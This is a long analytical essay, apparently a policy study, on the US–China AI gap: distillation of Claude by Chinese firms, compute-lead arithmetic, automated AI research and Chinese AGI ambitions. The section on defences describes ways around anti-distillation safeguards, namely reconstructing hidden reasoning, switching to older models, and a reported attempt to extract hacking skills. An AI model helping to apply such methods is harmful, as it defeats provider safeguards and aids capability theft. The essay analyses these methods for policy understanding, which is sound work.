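The September report also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. In between, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so the two figures should not be added. Some of the apparent growth may also reflect better detection by Anthropic.

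Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) per exchange, which puts the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba alone would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion by July. By Ho's account, distilling R1 took only about 4 billion.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and that Moonshot did this with about 300,000 requests in ten days. The companies could have trained on those answers, but they may also have wanted to serve customers without using their own scarce chips, so the exchanges can't all be assumed to be training examples.

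The MiniMax case is the clearest evidence that Chinese developers follow each American release. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, presumably because the new model's outputs were more useful for training than an older Claude's.

OpenAI and the US government have made similar claims. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to replicate American models. OpenAI has also said that recent campaigns involve cleaning data and training on preferences as well as collecting answers, according to America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies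 that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire said the White House had accused Moonshot of using illicitly obtained American data to train Kimi K3.

China's commerce ministry says the US government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers also dispute that distillation explains their progress. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

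Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used its February disclosure to argue for export controls. Outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. But people in China also talk about distillation as common practice. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, as saying Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Some Chinese models also produce replies that identify them as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation because the internet is full of text generated by both.

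### Turning a compute gap into months

IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting rented chips. ChinaTalk reports that IFP used the historical relationship between compute and AI ability to convert this advantage into a lead of about 13 months.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If the United States has *R* times as much effective compute as China, China is where the United States was when it had *R* times less than now. If American effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, then

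lead in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

Suppose that the amount of compute grows fivefold a year, and that better methods triple what each unit of compute can do. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and an advantage of 16 to 1 gives

ln(16) / ln(15) = 2.77 / 2.71 ≈ 1.02 years,

or about 12 months. IFP's 13 months would follow from slightly slower growth, about 13-fold a year.

IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, drawing on evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments. Because the formula is logarithmic, recovering half the lead is equivalent to quadrupling China's compute, which would cut the American advantage from 16:1 to 4:1. Ho's "several-fold" saving fits this estimate well. At 15-fold growth, distillation would recover three months if it doubled China's effective compute and eight months if it increased it sixfold.

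The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured. This supports the estimate somewhat, but other combinations of numbers would fit it too. The table shows the lead in months that the formula gives for different assumptions.

| American compute advantage | Effective compute grows 10-fold a year | 15-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
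| 10 to 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 16 to 1 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

With a 5-to-1 compute advantage and 15-fold growth, the formula predicts a lead of seven months without distillation. This is a problem for IFP, because 5 to 1 is the usual estimate for the two countries' total compute. AI Futures Project uses that ratio and expects China to be three to six months behind. With the tenfold gap that Ho discusses, the predicted lead would be ten months, which leaves only about three months to attribute to distillation. IFP's ratio is probably better for this purpose because it compares the top labs rather than whole countries, but the claim that distillation shortens the lead by half a year depends on using that ratio.

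The formula also assumes that both countries have equally good training methods at any given time, so the 13 months already include whatever China learns from American research. If Chinese developers had to use methods that were a year out of date, each of their chips would do a third as much useful work. The effective advantage would then be 48 to 1, and the lead would be about 17 months. IFP's figure is therefore an estimate of where China would be without distillation, and China could be further behind if it were also cut off from American ideas.

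There are few other estimates to compare with IFP's. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Khan also co-wrote IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

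China has stayed a few months behind the US since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute thinks that copying each American release explains this better than independent innovation does. But the formula gives a constant lead whenever the compute ratio and the growth rate stay constant, with or without copying. Ho guesses that the gap in ability has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little.

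Directly measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS notes that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody outside the companies has the data to do it. Test results don't show how much distillation helps either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, where distillation may work best, but Chinese companies may also have put most of their effort into those subjects because customers pay for them.

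### Why the gain could be smaller

Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but would not call it crucial to their post-training, mainly because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. Generating a model's attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's attempts can't replace them because the model has to learn from its own. Distilled examples mostly prepare a model for this stage. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model, and it learned to reason without examples to imitate, though less efficiently.

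He also points out that outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make the student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. He considers the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February negligible. MiniMax collected almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot had one of the best Chinese models that April.

His argument about reinforcement learning is strong, but preparing a model with distilled examples can save a lot of compute in that stage too. A model that solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in 20, it needs only about 20. CNAS similarly says that a better-prepared model can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so learns more advanced strategies. American models can also write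 the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, although Lambert thinks this was only a small experiment.

Lambert was writing in February, when Anthropic's counts were less than a tenth of their September level. The new counts weaken his argument that the amounts were small, but they don't affect his argument about reinforcement learning. He also sees value in distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because the American company's chips generate the data, and access to a banned model is much easier to get than tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

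Chinese companies could also replace some of the training data they get by distilling American models. American developers pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of people who could do the same work, but distillation is cheaper and faster. CNAS says China's industry for this kind of data is underdeveloped, which suggests that Chinese developers depend on distillation today. If they lost access to it, they might depend on it much less after a year or two.

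### Ideas, people and cheaper data

Knowing that something works is valuable even without the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and from limited public information. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible.

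American products also influence what Chinese companies try to build. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared. At the time, the company was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Copying an idea still takes time. Ho estimates that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the American company moved further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they have a lot to work out for themselves.

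Waiting also makes data cheaper. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks where a model can practise and be scored. Frontier companies pay extra for the newest environments and datasets, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, a developer that waits gets the same training for a tenth of the price and can spend the savings on chips. Partly for this reason, ChinaTalk suspects that fast following as a whole is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation.

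People carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs, but it is unclear how much this helps China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. Yet Ho believes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions remain in the United States. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. CEPA notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly prefers to hire people trained in China. These hires bring less first-hand knowledge of American labs.

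Stealing a model's weights could have a much larger effect than any of these channels, because the company that stole them would have the finished model without months of training. American companies have spent heavily on securing their weights, and distillation is attractive partly because it avoids that security. Anthropic's February and September disclosures about Chinese developers concern Claude's outputs, not theft of its weights. Fist and colleagues still want US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility.

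Chinese developers also have ideas of their own. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the working memory a model needs for long texts. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task, which avoids training a second model as a critic. A company with little compute has a reason to look for such savings, and it can take more risks because it loses less when a training run fails.

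Ho nevertheless thinks companies with more compute probably innovate faster. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also save more compute at a larger scale. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models. Rich companies can also pay the most for talented researchers.

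An idea changes the gap between the countries only if it helps one side more than the other. If a new method doubles what every chip can do and both countries adopt it, an advantage of 16 to 1 stays at 16 to 1. Chinese inventions therefore do little to close the gap unless Chinese companies keep them secret, which DeepSeek does not. Distillation helps the follower more because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. For this reason, Ho considers it the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute keep up.

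### Can American companies stop it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect requests meant to reveal it. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

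In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

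Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger the filter by mistake, but that their senders may have to pay for an answer they never get. These defences may also cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. A company would be unlikely to accept such costs if it thought distillation made no difference.

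The claimed reduction comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and a company can only count the harvesting it detects. Even a 99% cut could leave distillers with a lot of data. The four September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens at Lambert's rate. One per cent of that is 19 to 47 billion tokens, at least four times as many as it took to distil R1. The comparison is rough, because only part of the text was reasoning and a frontier model would need more examples than the models distilled from R1 did.

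Developers can also distil older models. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but found its defences too strong and switched to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was still a capable model to distil from, though further from the frontier.

Hidden reasoning can sometimes be reconstructed as well. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to write plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

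The defences are weakest for programming, because customers have to see the work they are paying for. When Claude fixes a bug, it reads files, edits them and runs tests, often on the customer's own computer. Each step is a tool call, an instruction to another program, and it appears in the response even when the reasoning behind it does not. The customer also sees the finished code and can test whether it works. A Chinese developer can train on the successful examples and then continue with its own reinforcement learning.

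Programming also seems to be what Chinese developers most want to copy. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in February, focused on it, and Alibaba's later campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks. ChinaTalk suggests that programming may be the most worrying skill to leave open to copying, because AI research is largely writing software.

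American companies could better protect their best models by offering them only inside their own products or to selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling direct access to its models, because the business is too important. If he is right, distillation will probably become slower and more expensive but not stop. The new restrictions may already be having an effect, since Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is having trouble with them.

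ByteDance may give the best indication of how well a Chinese company can do without distilling American models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling any outside model. According to AI Under Heaven, one reported motive was to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If ByteDance keeps to the ban and its models still match those of Alibaba and Moonshot, distillation probably helps less than IFP thinks, at least for a company that can afford plenty of chips. If ByteDance falls behind despite its money, higher estimates of distillation's value will look more convincing.

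## Will the gap widen as AI takes over AI research?

The gap will probably widen in 2027, though by less than in the boldest forecasts. AI models already do much of the work of building their successors. American companies have better models and far more compute to run them on, so their research could speed up more than Chinese research and extend their lead. But Chinese developers are automating their research too, and they can copy some of the American advances.

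### How a lead could feed on itself

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing the code that runs the training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to try. A better model can do more of both. It can suggest a change to the training method, test it on a small model and keep it if it works. The next large model then gets more ability out of the same chips and does even more of the work on its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI does all of it without people, though some use the term for any such feedback.

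An American company can use its best model for research months before releasing it, while nobody outside can distil it. It can also run more copies than a Chinese competitor could. China has many excellent human researchers, but automation makes people less important relative to the chips that AI researchers run on. Even before much automation, OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on labour, according to AI Futures Project. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the competition with China, concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

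Better models also bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so this second loop also favours the United States.

### When the leader pulls away and when it doesn't

For the gap to widen, the leader's extra research has to keep producing improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required ever more researchers. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. If the easy improvements run out, American companies will slow down first, and Chinese companies can narrow the gap while they still have easy improvements left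 to make.

Experiments also need compute. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed, a limit known as Amdahl's law. AI Futures Project modelled a company with a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, and found that progress sped up only 25-fold because chips were scarce. A shortage of compute would therefore weaken the feedback loop in both countries, but it wouldn't help China catch up, because the United States has more chips for experiments.

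Finally, for the gap to widen, the results have to stay secret. The AI Futures Project doubts that they will, because methods spread easily between companies. A Chinese company that learns of a discovery within weeks gets most of the benefit without paying for the failed experiments. Very strict security could prevent some leaks, but it would slow the leader down, since many researchers would quit rather than work on an isolated military base without phones.

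### Two developers seven months apart

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Progress is measured in months at the old American pace, with the leader starting at 7 and the follower at 0. From that day, the leader works twice as fast as before.

| What the follower does | Distance after 12 months | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
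| Also doubles its speed on the first day | 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Doubles its speed after seven months, when its models reach the leader's starting level | 14 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Speeds up by only 20% | 16.6 | 8.3 months | 13.1 months |
| Speeds up by 60%, because it copies half of the leader's extra speed | 11.8 | 5.9 months | 8.3 months |

If the follower speeds up by 20%, it reaches 14.4 after a year, while the leader reaches 31. The leader passed 14.4 after 3.7 months, so the lag is 8.3 months.

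If AI doubled the pace of progress in the US and China on the same day, China's seven-month lag would halve, because the same difference in ability would take half as long to cover. But speed-ups that come from better models should reach China later. If China's pace doubled only once its own models were good enough, it would stay seven months behind and the difference in ability would double.

In the case with copying, the lag first falls to 4.4 months and takes about a year and a half to return to seven. Anyone who watched only the lag would conclude that China was catching up, even though the distance would be growing the whole time.

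Something like the second row may have happened already. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the frontier began to advance 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. China's lag in months did not clearly grow afterwards, and Chinese developers seem to have sped up in the same way a little later. But a company's internal research agents may be harder to copy than reasoning models, which were fairly easy to imitate once people had seen one.

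### How strong is the loop so far?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

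IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorting them into categories. One copy of Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another rated the level of automation. Claude was therefore grading itself, and a systematic error in its judgement would affect the whole index.

Even an accurate index would not measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the real gain could be larger, but checking its work takes time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

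The same article describes how uneven Claude's research skills are:

- Claude is very good at reaching a goal someone else has set. When Anthropic asked models to speed up some training code, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.
- Claude can run a whole project if people choose the problem and the scoring. On one open question in AI safety, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
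- Claude's judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked Mythos Preview for the next step. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In a March survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

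Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that progress would double once researchers worked about five times faster, and thinks AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. If five is right, a real fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled progress. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a company can achieve with faster researchers and the same number of chips.

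Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. In their model it could if the product of three numbers exceeds one:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. They set it at 1, because both seem to triple every year.
- The second number is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity. They estimate about 9%.
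- The third is how many ECI points a company gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They use 6.5.

The result is

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

Each improvement then leads to another about 60% as large, so the improvements fade out, adding up to about two and a half times the first. For the loop to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to raise productivity by at least 15%.

The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2, which is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham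 and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The American lead could grow well before that. On 1 September the best American model was about five ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, American researchers would be about 50% more productive than Chinese researchers who used only Chinese models. The advantage would be smaller if the Chinese researchers also used Claude or ChatGPT, and larger if American companies had much better models in-house.

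Progress on AI research might also not carry over to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy. Computers can quickly check whether code runs faster, but not whether a business plan is good. The United States could pull far ahead in narrow abilities while the gap in broad ones hardly changes.

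### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Chinese developers have published plans and descriptions of techniques, but none appears to have published an estimate of how much AI has sped up its research, or anything comparable to Anthropic's index.

In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions proposed five stages of AI self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the first stage, AI carries out improvements that people designed, and in the last it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. The researchers gave no timetable. Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". MiniMax's researchers wrote that one of its models could run reinforcement-learning experiments and learn from the experience.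 jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Chinese companies clearly intend to automate their research, but it is hard to tell how far they have got. If the share of research led by AI depended only on the model's ability, a company six months behind Anthropic would have had AI leading less than 1% of its research in August, as Anthropic did in February, and would reach 26% around February 2027. A company whose staff use American models for coding could get there sooner, and one without enough chips to run thousands of agents would take longer.

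### The forecasts and what they assume

AI Futures Project described a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the US through 2028. The scenario assumes that US export controls remain leaky, that China pools most of its compute in one national project by 2027 while American companies keep theirs separate, and that China steals American secrets and finished models. The gap would probably be larger without these assumptions, and two of them look doubtful now that Washington has tightened its controls and China has not yet pooled its chips.

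The group's longer forecast depends on enforcement. With weak controls, a slight American lead in 2027 shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while with strong controls the United States keeps a large lead until 2035 or later. If AI does not start to speed up its own development until the 2030s, the group expects China to be in a strong position, because it could have plenty of its own chips by then.

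Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if policymakers tighten export controls, disrupt distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies. In its other scenario, policymakers do not act, and Chinese companies reach or pass the frontier. Anthropic has a commercial interest, so its forecast needs to be checked against the arithmetic.

Suppose the lag is 6.5 months at the end of 2026 and the American pace stays steady. China would then fall 12 months behind by the end of 2028 if it advanced at about 77% of the American pace, which is plausible if the November rule works. It would fall 24 months behind only if it advanced at 27% of that pace, so the upper end would require Chinese progress to almost collapse or American progress to accelerate enormously.

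Ahmed's late-November warning of a lag of up to nine months is less demanding, since China would fall that far behind if it advanced at about 80% of the American pace throughout 2027. Recent delays make this believable. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes a source who attributes the late arrival of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 partly to American safeguards against distillation. Another source estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027 if the company loses its overseas compute. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers for help with training.

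Others expect China to keep up or catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the United States has had about ten times China's computing infrastructure and nearly 12 times its private AI investment without gaining a durable lead, mainly because developers have found much more efficient methods. The China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (September 2026). But the same article reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models.

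More efficient methods could still give Chinese companies an unexpected gain. Zhipu says a new design allows GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, to match models with two to three trillion parameters. If the design cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, it would be worth about five months of progress, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The advantage would last only until American companies adopted something similar. Automated research could produce more such savings in both countries.

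### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

China seems most likely to be six to ten months behind the United States at the end of 2027. The lag would stay near six months if the US government licensed many of the affected data centres, smuggling made up for some of the others, and Chinese companies kept learning from American coding agents. It would reach ten months if China advanced at 70% of the American pace. The upper half of the range is more likely, because the chip rule, the safeguards against distillation and the automation of research all favour the United States that year.

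The range for the end of 2028 is much wider, perhaps four to 15 months. The gap could be at the lower end if training on Huawei chips succeeds, or if automation speeds up progress in both countries, which would shorten the lag between them. The upper end would require China to average about 65% of the American pace for two years. These ranges are judgements, and they assume neither country deliberately slows down.

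Two events could make China's lag far shorter or longer than estimated. If China stole the weights of a leading American model, most of the lag could disappear at once. An intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months, could instead widen the gap. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that better software alone could cause one. If American companies reached ten times their old pace and China did not, a seven-month lag would amount to almost six years of progress at the old pace.

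## Is China trying to win the same race?

Americans who talk about an AI race often mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Several Chinese start-ups say they want to build it. China's central government puts more effort into getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and into making AI chips at home. The large internet companies want to build AGI and to win customers, but they don't have enough chips for either. China's response to a US slowdown would depend on whose aims prevailed and on whether the central government changed its own.

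### What Beijing wants from AI

The government announced its main AI policy, "AI Plus", in 2024 and made it a top national priority in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by about the end of the decade. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify.

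Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and public services, rather than for AGI. German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* is more cautious, saying that Beijing prioritises broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier, which leaves room for it to pursue both.

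The five-year plan mentions AGI, but the mention alone is weak evidence of a state project to build it. In the draft, the government promised to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, without implying that it matches humans. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* adds that "exploring" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one route. In a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant notes that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replies that five-year plans matter more because officials' promotions usually depend on them.

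State money also goes mostly elsewhere. According to Chan, a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is robots and other "embodied AI". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 40% of the 50 billion yuan the company raised in its first outside funding round in May 2026, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. The government was one of several investors who supplied the other 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion). China does have a crash programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, but its goal is a self-sufficient chip industry.

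### What Beijing gave up by refusing the H200

Beijing blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, giving up computing power in the short term to protect demand for Chinese chips. A government that expected AGI within two years and thought AGI would decide the balance of power would have had a strong reason to import the chips.

The size of the sacrifice depends on who would have received the chips. IFP estimates that the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equalled about 13% of the compute available to Chinese developers in 2026. If the chips had raised every developer's compute by 13%, they would have been worth only about half a month of progress, assuming effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year.

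Giving all the chips to one developer could have made a much larger difference. A lab with a sixteenth of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, in line with IFP's ratio for the top labs, would have about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Another 600,000 would have given it nine times as much compute, equivalent to almost ten months of progress by the same formula. This is a crude upper estimate, because it combines figures from different dates and assumes that one company could use all the chips well at once. Even a third of that gain would have closed a large part of the gap with the United States.

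Beijing's refusal is therefore good evidence that in early 2026 it was not putting the race to AGI above every other goal. It is weaker evidence about the government's long-term ambitions. If Beijing expects the contest to last into the 2030s, it makes sense to accept a delay now in return for chips that Washington cannot cut off.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad, and by June 2026 the large ones were increasingly buying export-controlled B300s directly instead of through intermediaries, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. If Beijing expected this access to continue, refusing the H200 would have looked less damaging.

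### The companies that say they want AGI

In a July 2026 memo, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees to put AGI ahead of short-term sales. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that his priorities included AI that trains itself and what he called "extreme safety governance". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also told investors that his company would put open-source AGI research before commercial products, according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026).

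Such statements can help a company sell shares. Webull notes that Tang's memo, and a similar letter from MiniMax's founder a day earlier, came just as both companies were completing new fundraising and some existing shareholders became free to sell. But the start-ups' conduct suggests that they mean what they say. Liang invested about 20 billion yuan in his own company, and Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4.

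The large internet companies have more money but also more customers to serve. Alibaba also talks about AGI, and Chan reports that it plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting daily demand used the vast majority of his team's compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said Chinese developers were expert at getting the most out of few chips but lacked a "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

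Researchers at the same conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Tang thought the gap might even be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. Yao was more hopeful: he thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Tang's remark predates Kimi K3, but Liang still said this summer that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). If Tang and Liang are right, Chinese developers are already moving about as fast as they can, and a US pause would not by itself give them more chips.

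### Do open weights, adoption and robots help China reach the frontier?

Some people think China is winning a different contest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a "platform race", won by getting others to build on your technology. It argues that benchmark leads matter little because they change hands every month. But the United States has kept the overall lead on Epoch AI's index.

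China does lead in open-weight models. Nearly all of the largest and best of 2026 were Chinese, according to RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026). Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* found Chinese open-weight models in nine of the top ten places on a leaderboard from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That leaderboard doesn't count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

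This popularity does little to advance the frontier. When a business runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer usually gets none of the data and may earn nothing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether open-weight developers can build lasting businesses. Wide use can attract investors and give China influence over how other countries use AI, but so far American companies earn far more from their models.

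It is harder to say whether China leads in adoption at home. The 90% figure is a target, and Qian warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements. More users would eventually bring in more revenue, but in the short term serving them takes chips that could be used for research, as Lin's remark shows. More users also wouldn't necessarily provide better training data. Qian points out that Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another, and that raw data is hard to turn into the specialised data needed for post-training.

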